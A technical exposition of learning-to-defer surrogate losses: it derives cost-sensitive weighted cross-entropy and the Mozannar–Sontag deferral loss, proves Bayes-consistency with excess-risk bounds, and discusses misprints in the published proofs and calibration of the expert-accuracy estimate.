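The average cost of a rule now equals the system loss. The rule replaces both the classifier and the deferral rule. If it picks a class, the system predicts that class, and if it picks $\bot$, the expert decides.

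Suppose there are three classes and the true label is class 1. If the expert is right, the cost vector is $(0,1,1,0)$, where the last entry is the cost of deferring, so predicting class 1 and deferring both have zero cost. If the expert is wrong, the vector is $(0,1,1,1)$, and only predicting class 1 has zero cost. This vector is the same whichever wrong answer the expert gave.

The learner can compute the whole cost vector because every training triple $(x,y,m)$ includes the expert's answer. In use, the system receives $m$ only for the cases it defers. If a hospital had kept the radiologist's readings only for images that an earlier system deferred, the other examples would lack the cost of $\bot$, and the method would not apply to them directly.

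### Turning costs into weights

Ordinary training methods expect a correct label, not a list of costs. The bridge between the two is a set of weights, one for each action:

$$w_i=\max_j c(j)-c(i)$$

An action's weight is the amount it saves compared with the most expensive action on the same example. Now treat the example as $K+1$ copies of itself. Copy $i$ has action $i$ as its correct label and counts $w_i$ times. A rule that picks action $a$ gets copy $a$ right and all the other copies wrong, so its weighted misclassification error is

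$$\sum_{i\neq a}w_i=\sum_i w_i-w_a=c(a)+\Big(\sum_i w_i-\max_j c(j)\Big)$$

The bracket does not contain $a$, so it adds the same amount for every action on a given example, though that amount may differ between examples. A rule that minimises the average weighted error therefore also minimises the average cost.

| True label: class 1 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | $\bot$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
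| Expert right: cost | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Expert right: weight | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Expert right: weighted error | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Expert wrong: cost | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expert wrong: weight | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expert wrong: weighted error | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Whichever label the classifier predicts, and also if it defers, the weighted error is 1 more than the cost when the expert is right and equal to the cost when the expert is wrong. In both running examples, averaging over labels and expert answers therefore leaves a gap equal to the probability that the expert is right, which is the same for every decision.

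| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | $\bot$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A: expected cost | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Input A: expected weight | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Input A: expected weighted error | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Input B: expected cost | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| Input B: expected weight | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Input B: expected weighted error | 0.9 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.0 |

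The expected weights are the class probabilities followed by the expert accuracy $q$. The action with the largest expected weight is $\bot$ on A and class 1 on B, which matches the Bayes rule.

### The general surrogate

The weighted error is still an error count, and gradient descent cannot lower it. The remedy is the one that leads from the ordinary error count to cross-entropy. Let the model produce $K+1$ scores $g_i(x)$ with softmax values $p_i(x)$, and replace the error on copy $i$ by $-\log p_i$. The result is the general surrogate of Mozannar and Sontag:

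$$\widetilde L_{CE}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K+1}\Big(\max_j c(j)-c(i)\Big)\log p_i(x)$$

If the only actions are the $K$ classes and every mistake has a cost of 1, the true label has weight 1 and all other labels have weight 0, so the loss is the ordinary cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$. With the costs of deferral, the formula gives the deferral loss $L_{CE}$, which adds $-\log p_\bot$ to the cross-entropy whenever the expert is right.

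To find the minimiser, fix an input $x$ and let the scores take any values there. Write $\bar w_i$ for the expected weight of action $i$ at $x$ and $\bar W$ for the sum of these weights. The expected loss is

$$-\sum_i\bar w_i\log p_i=\bar W\Big(-\sum_i t_i\log p_i\Big),\qquad t_i=\frac{\bar w_i}{\bar W}$$

The numbers $t_i$ are non-negative and sum to one, so the bracket is an ordinary cross-entropy in which $t$ takes the place of the class probabilities. It is lowest at $p=t$, by the same inequality as before. Each action's share of the softmax is therefore proportional to its expected weight:

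$$p_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\max_j c(j)\mid x]-\mathbb{E}[c(i)\mid x]}{\bar W}$$

The first term of the numerator is the same for every action, and so is the denominator. The action with the highest share, and hence the highest score, is the one with the lowest expected cost. This is the consistency result that Mozannar and Sontag prove as their first proposition. (If an action has zero expected weight, its share approaches zero without reaching it. If $\bar W$ itself is zero, all actions always cost the same and any choice is optimal.)

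Their own proof sets the derivative of the expected loss with respect to each score $g_k$ to zero. This derivative is $\bar W p_k-\bar w_k$, which is zero exactly when $p_k=t_k$. That point is a minimum because the loss is convex in the scores, as each $-\log p_i$ is convex and is multiplied by a nonnegative weight. The loss is generally not convex in the parameters of a neural network that computes the scores.

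An example with unequal costs shows what the general formula adds. Suppose 20% of patients with a certain X-ray have pneumonia. Missing a case costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1, whether the model or the radiologist makes the mistake. The radiologist misses pneumonia in 10% of these patients who have it and raises a false alarm for 30% of those who don't.

| Case | Probability | Costs: healthy, pneumonia, $\bot$ | Weights: healthy, pneumonia, $\bot$ |
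|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, radiologist right | 0.18 | 10, 0, 0 | 0, 10, 10 |
| Pneumonia, radiologist wrong | 0.02 | 10, 0, 10 | 0, 10, 0 |
| Healthy, radiologist right | 0.56 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Healthy, radiologist wrong | 0.24 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Average | | 2.00, 0.80, 0.44 | 0.80, 2.00, 2.36 |

If every mistake had the same cost, the system should predict "healthy", which is wrong 20% of the time, compared with 26% for the radiologist. With the costs in the table, deferring has the lowest expected cost. The surrogate's minimiser has shares of 0.155, 0.388 and 0.457, so $\bot$ has the highest score.

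Subtracting each cost from the largest cost keeps the weights from being negative. A negative weight would let the loss fall without limit as the corresponding $p_i$ went to zero. Subtracting from any larger number would also preserve the ranking, but it would bring the shares closer together. If every weight in the X-ray example were 10 minus the cost, even for healthy patients, the shares would be 0.299, 0.344 and 0.357. Deferral would still come first, but a small error in the learned scores could reverse the order.

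### Older ways to learn from costs

With two actions, the weight on the lower-cost action is the difference between the two costs, and the other weight is zero. Each example then has a single label and counts in proportion to the cost of a mistake on it. Lin (2014) describes this binary case as well understood, crediting a 2003 reweighting method by Zadrozny and colleagues, but calls the multiclass case ongoing research.

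One weight per example is not enough when there are more than two actions. The cost vectors $(0,1,5)$ and $(0,5,1)$ have the same lowest-cost action and the same average cost of a mistake, but the worst choice is the third action in the first vector and the second action in the other. A heuristic that weights each example by its average misclassification cost treats them alike. Abe and Zadrozny's patent application, *Methods for multi-class cost-sensitive learning*, says this heuristic lacks theoretical motivation and performs poorly in practice. The weights defined above preserve the difference, since they are $(5,4,0)$ for the first vector and $(5,0,4)$ for the second.

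Those weights are older than the work on deferral. Abe, Zadrozny and Langford (2004), in *An iterative method for multi-class cost-sensitive learning*, expanded the data by pairing every input with every possible label. In the basic form of this expansion, each pair's weight is the largest cost on the example minus the cost of that label, as in the 2020 surrogate. Their full algorithm combines the expansion with boosting, which builds a predictor in rounds, and revises the weights as it goes. That lets it use any binary classification algorithm as its component.

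In *Error Limiting Reductions Between Classification Tasks* (2005), Beygelzimer, Dani and colleagues also reduced multiclass cost-sensitive problems to binary ones, with a guarantee that a low error rate on the binary problem leads to a low cost on the original. They pointed out that cost-sensitive classification can express any supervised task with finitely many choices and a bounded loss. Learning to defer is such a task, so a reduction of some kind was available fifteen years before anyone used it for this purpose.

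A second family of methods lowers the scores of expensive actions instead of raising those of cheap ones. Lee, Lin and Wahba introduced the idea in 2004 in a multiclass support vector machine, and Pires and colleagues studied this kind of loss for general costs in 2013. In the form used by Foster and Krishnamurthy (2018), in *Contextual bandits with surrogate losses*, and with its scale parameter set to 1, the loss is

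$$L_{\text{hinge}}=\sum_i c(i)\,\max(1+s_i,\,0),\qquad \sum_i s_i=0$$

The scores $s_i$ must sum to zero, so the highest is never negative. The term for the chosen action is then at least $c(a)$, and the loss is never smaller than the cost.

To find the minimiser, let $u_i=1+s_i$. With $n$ actions, the $u_i$ must sum to $n$, and each positive unit of $u_i$ adds the expected cost of action $i$ to the expected loss. The minimiser therefore assigns the whole total to the action with the lowest expected cost. On input A, where $n=4$, the best scores are $-1$ for each of the three classes and $3$ for $\bot$, with an expected loss of $4\times0.4=1.6$. Giving the 3 to class 1 instead would raise the expected loss to 2. This loss is therefore also consistent, but its optimal scores show only which action is best. They would be the same on A if the expert were right 99% of the time, whereas the softmax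 shares would change.

A more direct method is to use regression to predict the cost of every action, then choose the action with the lowest prediction. Wang and colleagues show that the choice of regression loss matters. With $n$ examples, their guarantee for squared loss bounds the excess cost at order $1/\sqrt n$. Binary cross-entropy, which treats a cost between 0 and 1 as a probability, improves this to order $1/n$ when the best rule has almost zero cost, which in deferral would mean that the classifier or the expert is right on nearly every input. Both guarantees assume that the model class contains the true expected costs, a strong condition for a small model. In deferral, regression would estimate the expert's error rate separately from the class probabilities.

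Mozannar and Sontag present their general surrogate as new. They compare it only with losses that Chen, Gummadi and colleagues derived in 2019 for learning one-step decisions, and call their own a simpler alternative. They do not cite the data expansion of 2004, although training a softmax classifier with weighted cross-entropy on a data set expanded in that way minimises exactly the same loss. The general formula is therefore only modestly new. The more important step was to treat a fallible expert as one more action, whose cost can be computed from the recorded answer $m$.

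That step also settled whether rejection learning has a consistent loss for more than two classes. Earlier methods trained one function to classify and another to reject, each with its own part of the loss. Ni and colleagues showed in 2019 that the existing losses of this kind cannot be consistent for more than two classes, but left open whether a consistent loss existed. In the 2020 construction, rejection is one more output of the same softmax and is compared directly with the classes, so an existing network needs only one extra output and a different loss function.

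### Replacing the log loss

Nothing in the weighting identity depends on logarithms. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, therefore started from an arbitrary multiclass loss $\ell(i,f)$, where $f$ is the list of scores and $i$ the correct label, and defined

$$\widetilde\ell(c,f)=\sum_{i=1}^{K+1}\Big(\max_j c(j)-c(i)\Big)\,\ell(i,f)$$

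They proved that if $\ell$ is Bayes-consistent for ordinary classification, then $\widetilde\ell$ is Bayes-consistent for cost-sensitive classification, and therefore for deferral. The proof is similar to the one for the log loss. At a fixed input, the expected value of $\widetilde\ell$ is $\bar W\sum_i t_i\,\ell(i,f)$. Apart from the factor $\bar W$, this is the expected loss in an imaginary classification problem with $K+1$ classes whose probabilities are $t_i$. Minimizing a consistent loss gives the highest score to the most likely class in that problem, which corresponds to the action with the lowest expected cost in the original one.

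The family includes a squared loss, which for ordinary classification is $\sum_j f_j^2-2f_y$. This differs only by a constant from the squared distance between the scores and a vector with 1 for the true label and 0 elsewhere. The weighted version fits the scores to the shares $t_i$ by least squares. The guarantee does not cover the Crammer–Singer loss, because that loss is not Bayes-consistent even for ordinary classification.

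Charusaie and colleagues also bounded how much cost a learner risks by stopping short of the minimum. For the log loss, a short argument shows where the bound comes from. At a given input, let $D$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\sum_i t_i\log(t_i/p_i)$, which measures how far the softmax is from its ideal value. The surrogate exceeds its minimum by $\bar W D$. If the top score marks action $a$ while the cheapest action is $b$, the excess cost is $\bar W(t_b-t_a)$. Because $p_a$ is at least $p_b$, the difference $t_b-t_a$ can be no larger than $\sum_i|t_i-p_i|$, and by Pinsker's inequality this sum is at most $\sqrt{2D}$. Hence

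$$\text{excess cost}\ \le\ \sqrt{2\,\bar W\times\text{excess surrogate loss}}$$

For deferral with unit costs, $\bar W=1+q$, which is at most 2. A model whose surrogate loss is within 0.0001 of the minimum therefore has a system loss within 0.02 of the best possible. Charusaie and colleagues state a bound with a looser constant. For costs of at most 1, their bound is $4\sqrt K$ times the square root of the excess surrogate loss, or about 0.13 in this example with ten classes. Needlessly large weights also loosen the bound. In the X-ray example, subtracting every cost from 10 would raise $\bar W$ from 5.16 to 26.76.

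This answers part of Mao's objection that Bayes-consistency guarantees nothing to a learner who stops near the minimum, because for the log loss, being near the minimum does limit the excess cost. The square root makes the guarantee weak, however, since halving the bound on excess cost requires cutting the excess surrogate loss to a quarter. In Charusaie and colleagues' analysis, the number of examples that is enough to guarantee an excess system loss of $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^4$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for a learner who could minimise the system loss directly. These are upper bounds, and far fewer examples may be enough in practice.

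This minimum is also taken over all functions, so a small model may be unable to come near it however long it trains. Charusaie and colleagues add a separate term for this shortfall, but their theory does not determine how large it is.

### When the model is too small to match the probabilities

In *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency*, Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe studied a setting where that shortfall matters. Their model class contains the lowest-cost decision rule but not the probabilities that determine it. Unlike in realizable consistency, even that rule may make errors.

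Their main example has two features and two equally common labels, $y=1$ and $y=-1$. The feature $x_2$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and $x_1$ is normally distributed with mean $y\,x_2$ and standard deviation $x_2$. The probability of a positive label is then a sigmoid of $2x_1/x_2$, which no linear score can reproduce because it depends on a ratio. However, the rule with the lowest expected cost has a straight-line boundary. If a missed positive has five times the cost of a false alarm, this rule predicts positive when $x_1\ge-0.80\,x_2$. Other cost ratios give lines with other slopes.

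A linear model trained with ordinary cross-entropy uses only $x_1$, because the two labels are mirror images of each other, so its boundary is a vertical line. Adjusting the threshold for the costs after training shifts this line sideways but cannot tilt it, so no threshold recovers the lowest-cost rule unless both mistakes cost the same.

Putting the costs into the loss helps but is not always enough. Finocchiaro and colleagues analyse a weighted cross-entropy that multiplies the log loss on each label by the cost of getting that label wrong, which is the general surrogate of 2020 with two actions. They prove that it finds the linear rule with the lowest cost if the linear model with the lowest surrogate loss has the right boundary, and they construct a distribution on which that model has the wrong one. The consistency proof for the general surrogate therefore cannot extend to linear models,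 even when the best possible rule is linear.

Piecewise linear losses do better. Finocchiaro and colleagues consider *embeddings*, convex losses that assign each decision a point in the space of scores, equal the decision's cost at that point, and are minimized at the point of the lowest-cost decision. The hinge loss is the standard example. They prove that an embedding leads to the lowest-cost rule in the class whenever the class contains the best possible rule and can produce scores arbitrarily close to the assigned points. A linear score followed by a squashing function meets the second condition. The sum-to-zero hinge loss above has the same structure, except that at its optimal points the loss is $n$ times the cost. Embeddings work in small models because the model has to represent only the decision, not the probabilities.

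Their experiments used linear models and 500 examples from each data set. The table gives the average cost on new cases over 100 random seeds, with standard errors between about 0.01 and 0.04.

| Data set | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, then thresholds | Weighted cross-entropy | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial example | 0.412 | 0.395 | 0.364 | 0.353 |
| German Credit, two classes | 0.796 | 0.685 | 0.627 | 0.625 |
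| German Credit with a deferral option | 0.699 | – | 0.581 | 0.538 |
| Student Performance, three classes | 0.785 | 0.841 | 0.782 | 0.792 |
| Diabetes, three classes | 0.726 | 0.741 | 0.746 | 0.716 |

On the two-class problems, both cost-sensitive losses beat cross-entropy with a threshold search. With three classes, the two cost-sensitive losses and plain cross-entropy are too close to rank. The third option in the deferral row has a fixed cost of 0.5 and involves no expert, so the row is less relevant to learning to defer than it looks. Always choosing that option would give an average cost of 0.5, which is lower than any of the trained models achieved.

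The multiclass rows do not test the 2020 surrogate either, because for more than two classes, Finocchiaro and colleagues' weighted cross-entropy compresses the costs for each true label into a single weight. They acknowledge that this can lose information, because two cost tables with different best decisions can produce the same weights. The 2020 surrogate avoids that loss by keeping a weight for every action. Their theorems do not establish how it behaves in small models with three or more actions, which is the situation in deferral. In a further test with a four-layer network, the advantage of the embeddings shrank, as expected if the advantage comes from limited capacity.

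## Cross-entropy with a deferral class

With unit costs, the general surrogate gives a weight of 1 to the true label, 0 to every other class, and 1 to deferral if the expert is right. That leaves at most two terms, which make up the deferral loss of Mozannar and Sontag:

$$L_{CE}=-\log p_y(x)-\mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log p_\bot(x),\qquad p_i(x)=\frac{e^{g_i(x)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{g_k(x)}+e^{g_\bot(x)}}$$

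The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, except that $\bot$ now takes a share of the softmax.

This loss amounts to ordinary cross-entropy on an expanded data set, which contains each example once with its true label and, if the expert was right, again with the label $\bot$. Suppose 100 training cases share input A, with 50 in class 1, 30 in class 2 and 20 in class 3. The expert is right on 60 of them, which adds 60 labels of $\bot$. Of the 160 labels, 31% are class 1 and 37.5% are $\bot$. Minimizing cross-entropy fits the softmax to these frequencies, so $\bot$ gets the highest score and the system defers, as the Bayes rule requires.

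### Adding deferral to an existing classifier

Once the network has its extra output unit, only the loss has to change. For a single example, it is one line of code:

```python
p = softmax(scores)    # K + 1 numbers, the last one for deferral
loss = -log(p[y]) - (m == y) * log(p[-1])
```

A real program would compute the logarithm of the softmax directly, because a very small probability can round to zero before the program takes its logarithm. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, Mozannar and Sontag gave their network 11 outputs. They also tried a separate network for the score of $\bot$ and got identical results.

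The loss uses $m$ only to check whether it equals $y$, so each training example needs just one bit about the expert.

In use, the system predicts the class with the highest score, or asks the expert if $\bot$ has the highest score. The algorithm in the paper's appendix has a mistake in this step. It sets $r(x)$ to the sign of $g_\bot-\max_k g_k$, which is 1 or −1 except in a tie, but then uses the classifier only if $r(x)=0$. A program that followed it literally would defer almost every case. It should use the classifier when $g_\bot$ is below the highest class score.

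The training loss does not approach zero, even for a perfect system. When the expert is right, the loss depends on both $p_y$ and $p_\bot$, which come from the same softmax. They sum to at most 1, so their product is at most 1/4 and the loss is at least $2\log 2=1.386$. If the expert is right on 90% of the training examples, the average loss cannot fall below $0.9\times1.386=1.25$. A loss that levels off near this bound does not indicate a fault, and the system's accuracy on held-out cases is a better measure of progress.

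### What one example does to the scores

The derivative of $-\log p_y$ with respect to a score $g_i$ is $p_i-\mathbf{1}[i=y]$, and the derivative of $-\log p_\bot$ is $p_i-\mathbf{1}[i=\bot]$. Adding the second only when the expert is right gives the gradient of the deferral loss:

$$\frac{\partial L_{CE}}{\partial g_i}=(1+\mathbf{1}[m=y])\,p_i-\mathbf{1}[i=y]-\mathbf{1}[i=\bot\text{ and }m=y]$$

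Gradient descent raises scores with negative derivatives and lowers scores with positive ones. The table shows an example with three classes, where class 1 is the true label.

| | Class 1 (true) | Class 2 | Class 3 | $\bot$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Softmax | 0.534 | 0.197 | 0.072 | 0.197 |
| Derivative if the expert is wrong | −0.466 | 0.197 | 0.072 | 0.197 |
| Derivative if the expert is right | 0.069 | 0.393 | 0.145 | −0.607 |

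When the expert is wrong, the gradient is that of ordinary cross-entropy with $K+1$ classes, where $\bot$ is one of the incorrect classes. Gradient descent therefore pushes up the score of the true class and pushes down all the others.

When the expert is right, the scores of the wrong classes fall twice as steeply as before. The derivative for the true class is $2p_y-1$, so its score falls whenever $p_y$ exceeds one half, even though predicting it would be correct. The derivative for $\bot$ is $2p_\bot-1$, so its score rises while $p_\bot$ is below one half, and the two actions settle at a probability of one half each. Both actions are right on such an example, so any preference between them comes from other examples with similar inputs, on some of which the expert errs or the label differs.

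If $p_y$ is below one half, the true class's score still rises when the expert is right. The network therefore keeps learning to classify cases that the expert could handle. This does no harm if the network can represent any function, but a small network may use up capacity on them that it needs for other cases. Mozannar and Sontag added a weight $\alpha$ to the first term to reduce this effect.

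*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the gradient for any number of experts, each with a separate deferral output. The factor in front of $p_i$ is 1 plus the number of experts who are right. With a single expert, the factor is 1 or 2, so an example the expert gets right has up to twice the influence of one the expert gets wrong.

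The second derivatives have the same factor. In matrix form they are

$$\nabla^2L_{CE}=(1+\mathbf{1}[m=y])\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}\big)$$

For any vector $v$, the product $v^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top)v$ is the variance of a random variable that equals $v_i$ with probability $p_i$. If $v$ has length 1, its entries differ by at most $\sqrt2$, so the variance is at most 1/2. The maximum curvature is therefore 1/2 when the expert is wrong and 1 when the expert is right.

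### The proof of Bayes-consistency

The deferral loss is Bayes-consistent because the general surrogate is. A short direct proof also gives the optimal softmax in terms of $\eta$ and $q$.

As with the Bayes rule, the scores may be any functions of $x$, so we can minimise the expected loss at each $x$ separately.

*Taking expectations.* At a fixed $x$, the label is $k$ with probability $\eta_k$. The expected value of $\mathbf{1}[m=y]$ is the probability that the expert is right:

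$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\eta_k\,\Pr(m=k\mid x,\,y=k)=\Pr(m=y\mid x)=q$$

Since the scores depend only on $x$, the expected loss at that input is

$$C(g)=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\eta_k\log p_k-q\log p_\bot$$

This step allows the expert's answer to depend on the label and any side information, because only the expert's overall accuracy at $x$ remains in the formula.

*Differentiating.* Averaging the gradient for one example over the label and the expert's answer gives

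$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial g_k}=(1+q)\,p_k-\eta_k,\qquad \frac{\partial C}{\partial g_\bot}=(1+q)\,p_\bot-q$$

Setting these derivatives to zero gives

$$p_k=\frac{\eta_k}{1+q},\qquad p_\bot=\frac{q}{1+q}$$

The right-hand sides sum to 1, as the values of a softmax must. If all the probabilities are positive, the scores $g_k=\log\eta_k$ and $g_\bot=\log q$ produce these values. Because $C$ is convex, this point is a minimum. Adding the same constant to every score gives other minimisers with the same softmax.

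All the shares have the same denominator, so the highest-scoring class is the most likely class, and $p_\bot\ge\max_kp_k$ holds exactly when $q\ge\max_k\eta_k$. The choice of class and the choice to defer therefore both match the Bayes rule.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | $\bot$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A: chance that the action is right | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | |
| Input A: softmax, after dividing by 1.6 | 0.3125 | 0.1875 | 0.125 | 0.375 | defer |
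| Input B: chance that the action is right | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.8 | |
| Input B: softmax, after dividing by 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.444 | predict class 1 |

The mixture loss defers on B because it compares the expert's error with an entropy. The cross-entropy loss instead compares the classifier's probability of being right with the expert's, both divided by the same number.

The published proof seems to contain a misprint at the condition for $\bot$. The denominator on the left sums over the ordinary classes only:

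$$\frac{e^{g_\bot}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{g_k}}=\frac{q}{1+q}$$

At the true optimum on input A, the left side is $0.375/0.625=0.6$ and the right side is 0.375, so the printed condition does not hold. Scores that satisfied it would give $\bot$ only 0.273 of the softmax. If the classes divided the rest in proportion to their probabilities, class 1 would get 0.364 and the system would predict on A when it should defer. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, correctly restate the condition with $\bot$ included in the sum. The error does not affect the theorem.

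No finite scores attain the minimum if the expert has zero probability of being right at $x$ or if some class has zero probability there, although the published theorem states that some pair of functions attains it.

This case is common in training. When every input occurs only once, the data give it one label and one expert answer, as if both were certain. A network flexible enough to memorise the data would drive $p_y$ towards 1 where the expert was wrong. Where the expert was right, it would drive both $p_y$ and $p_\bot$ towards one half, and so learn nothing about whether to trust the classifier or the expert on those inputs. To estimate $\eta$ and $q$ usefully, the network must give similar outputs for similar inputs.

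Consistency was harder to achieve with the older design, which used separate functions for classifying and rejecting. For two classes, Mozannar and Sontag adapted an exponential loss of this kind from rejection learning and made it consistent by letting one of its parameters vary with the input. If asking the expert carries no penalty, that parameter must equal $\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$, which is 1.22 on input A and 2 on input B. A learner would therefore need to know $q$, the expert's accuracy, at every input before training. The deferral loss has no such parameter, and a model trained with it learns $q$ from the recorded answers.

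### How close to the minimum is close enough?

Training at best gets close to the minimum of the deferral loss, and no minimum exists if some probability is zero. Bayes-consistency in the sense of limits therefore also requires a proof that a small excess in the deferral loss guarantees a small excess in the system loss.

The bound that Pinsker's inequality gave for the general surrogate supplies it. With unit costs, the sum of the expected weights is $1+q$, so the excess system loss at a single input is at most $\sqrt{2(1+q)}$, and hence at most 2, times the square root of the excess deferral loss there. The square root is concave, so the bound survives averaging over inputs:

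$$\text{excess system loss}\ \le\ 2\sqrt{\text{excess deferral loss}}$$

If the excess deferral loss tends to zero, so does the excess system loss. This completes the proof of Bayes-consistency, including cases where no finite scores attain the minimum.

The factor of 2 cannot be smaller if the bound is to hold in general. Suppose the label is certain and the expert is right 90% of the time. The ideal softmax assigns 0.526 to the true class and 0.474 to $\bot$. A model that assigns 0.5 to each has an excess deferral loss of 0.00263, but the tie goes to the expert, so the excess system loss is 0.1. The bound is 0.103. As the expert's accuracy approaches 100%, the ratio of the excess system loss to the bound approaches 1.

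Away from near-ties, the guarantee is better than the square root suggests. Suppose that at every input the best action is more likely to be right than any other action by at least $\gamma$. If a wrong decision costs $\Delta$ at some input, the excess deferral loss there is at least $\Delta^2/4$. Since $\Delta\ge\gamma$, this is at least $\gamma\Delta/4$, and averaging gives

$$\text{excess system loss}\ \le\ \frac{4}{\gamma}\times\text{excess deferral loss}$$

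Inputs A and B both have $\gamma=0.1$. On a population of such inputs, an excess deferral loss of 0.0001 limits the excess system loss to 0.004, compared with 0.02 from the general bound.

With $J$ experts, the expected weights sum to 1 plus the sum of the experts' accuracies. This is at most $J+1$, so the constant becomes $\sqrt{2(J+1)}$, which equals 2 for one expert. Montreuil and colleagues quote this constant from earlier theory. It does not depend on the number of classes, unlike the constant of $4\sqrt K$ from Charusaie and colleagues.

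*Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) gives a more general theorem that applies to many base losses and to limited model classes, with constants that depend on each expert's lowest and highest cost. For costs between 0 and 1, combining the theorem with the bound $\sqrt{2\times\text{excess}}$ for ordinary cross-entropy gives a constant of $\sqrt2\,(J+1)$ for $J$ experts. With one expert this is 2.83, so the constant of 2 is sharper. For a limited class, the theorem also contains terms for the gap between the best average loss a single model can reach and the average from choosing a different model at each input. These terms can be large for a small model.

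### Is the deferral loss an upper bound on the system loss?

The 2020 theorem also states that the deferral loss is never smaller than the system loss. The proof considers the two ways the system can err. If the classifier predicts a wrong class, that class has a share of at least $p_y$. If the system defers, $p_\bot\ge p_y$. In both cases $p_y$ is at most one half, from which the proof concludes that $-\log p_y$ is at least 1.

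That conclusion is correct for base-2 logarithms, but with natural logarithms $-\log\tfrac12$ is only 0.693. Suppose a two-class model assigns probability 0.48 to the true class, 0.50 to the other class and 0.02 to $\bot$, and the expert is wrong. The system predicts the wrong class, so its loss is 1, but the deferral loss is only 0.734.

Mozannar and Sontag write the logarithm without a base. Base 2 would also explain the factor of two in their proof for the mixture loss. With natural logarithms, the correct upper bound on the system loss is $L_{CE}/\log2$, or 1.44 times the deferral loss. Changing the base multiplies the loss and its gradient by a constant, so it doesn't affect the minimiser or the consistency proof. In plain gradient descent, it is equivalent to changing the learning rate.

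Even in base 2, the upper bound is seldom informative. Every example on which the expert is right adds at least 2 to the total loss, so the average loss is at least twice the expert's accuracy. If the expert is right more than half the time, the bound exceeds 1, which an error rate can never do anyway. On input B, the lowest possible expected loss is 2.35 in base 2, while the Bayes rule errs 10% of the time. The rate is more useful because it measures the distance from the minimum rather than from zero.

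### Reading the expert's accuracy off the softmax

At the optimum, $p_\bot=q/(1+q)$ and $1-p_\bot=1/(1+q)$. Dividing the first by the second recovers the expert's accuracy, and dividing each class's share by the same number recovers the class probabilities:

$$\hat q=\frac{p_\bot}{1-p_\bot},\qquad\hat\eta_k=\frac{p_k}{1-p_\bot}$$

On input A, $\hat q=0.375/0.625=0.6$ and $\hat\eta_1=0.3125/0.625=0.5$. On input B, $\hat q=0.444/0.556=0.8$. One network therefore estimates both quantities in the Bayes rule.

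These estimates would let a hospital tell its staff how likely an error is, whether the classifier or the expert decides. They would also help when the expert has time for only some of the cases. In their chest X-ray experiments, Mozannar and Sontag set the coverage by ranking cases on $g_\bot-\max_kg_k$ and deferring those at the top. At the optimum, this score equals the logarithm of $q/\max_k\eta_k$, so it ranks cases by the ratio of the expert's accuracy to the classifier's. But deferring a case reduces expected errors by the difference between the two accuracies, $q-\max_k\eta_k$.

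The two rankings can differ. Suppose the expert has a 0.68 probability of being correct on one X-ray and the classifier 0.50, while on another the probabilities are 1.00 and 0.79. The first X-ray has the higher ratio (1.36 compared with 1.27), but deferring the second removes more expected errors (0.21 compared with 0.18). To minimise errors with a fixed number of referrals, it is better to rank by $\hat q-\max_k\hat\eta_k$, provided that the estimates are accurate.

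Verma and Nalisnick pointed out that the estimates $\hat q$ of the expert's accuracy may not be valid probabilities. An accuracy is at most 1, so the ideal $p_\bot$ is at most one half, but a trained model's softmax can exceed that. If $p_\bot=0.7$, for example, then $\hat q=0.7/0.3\approx2.33$.

Verma and Nalisnick trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% of the time on the other five. The estimate $\hat q$ exceeded 1 on 3,940 of the 10,000 test images. After they rounded these values down to 1, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the estimated accuracy and how often the expert was right, was 7.58%. The rounded values are valid probabilities, but they still imply that the expert is certain to be right on those 3,940 images, although the expert was right at most 75% of the time on any class.

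Using $p_\bot$ as the estimate of the probability that the expert is correct keeps the estimate below 1 but makes it far too low. For a perfect expert, the ideal $p_\bot$ is 0.5, while the true probability is 1. In another test, with an expert who knew seven of the ten classes perfectly, the calibration error of $p_\bot$ was 37.15%, compared with 3.32% for $\hat q$.

Such high values of $p_\bot$ probably arise on new inputs, since the loss penalizes them on training examples. Once $p_\bot$ exceeds one half, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score of $\bot$ is positive even when the expert is right (it is then $2p_\bot-1$), so a gradient step lowers that score on every example. Suppose training produces class scores of 5, 0 and 0 and a $\bot$ score of 5 on images that the expert labels correctly. The top class and $\bot$ then each have probability just under one half, and $\hat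 q$ is just below 1. On a new image that could belong to either of two classes, the class scores might be 2, 2 and 0 while the $\bot$ score stays at 5. Then $p_\bot=0.90$ and $\hat q=9.4$. Uncertainty about the class has increased the estimate of the expert's accuracy, although nothing about the expert has changed.

The decision can still be right when $\hat q$ takes an impossible value. In this last example, deferring is right if the expert is reliable on such images. The consistency proof also still holds, because it concerns the optimum, where $\hat q$ equals $q$. But $\hat q$ will mislead anyone who uses it to judge risk or to choose which cases to refer.

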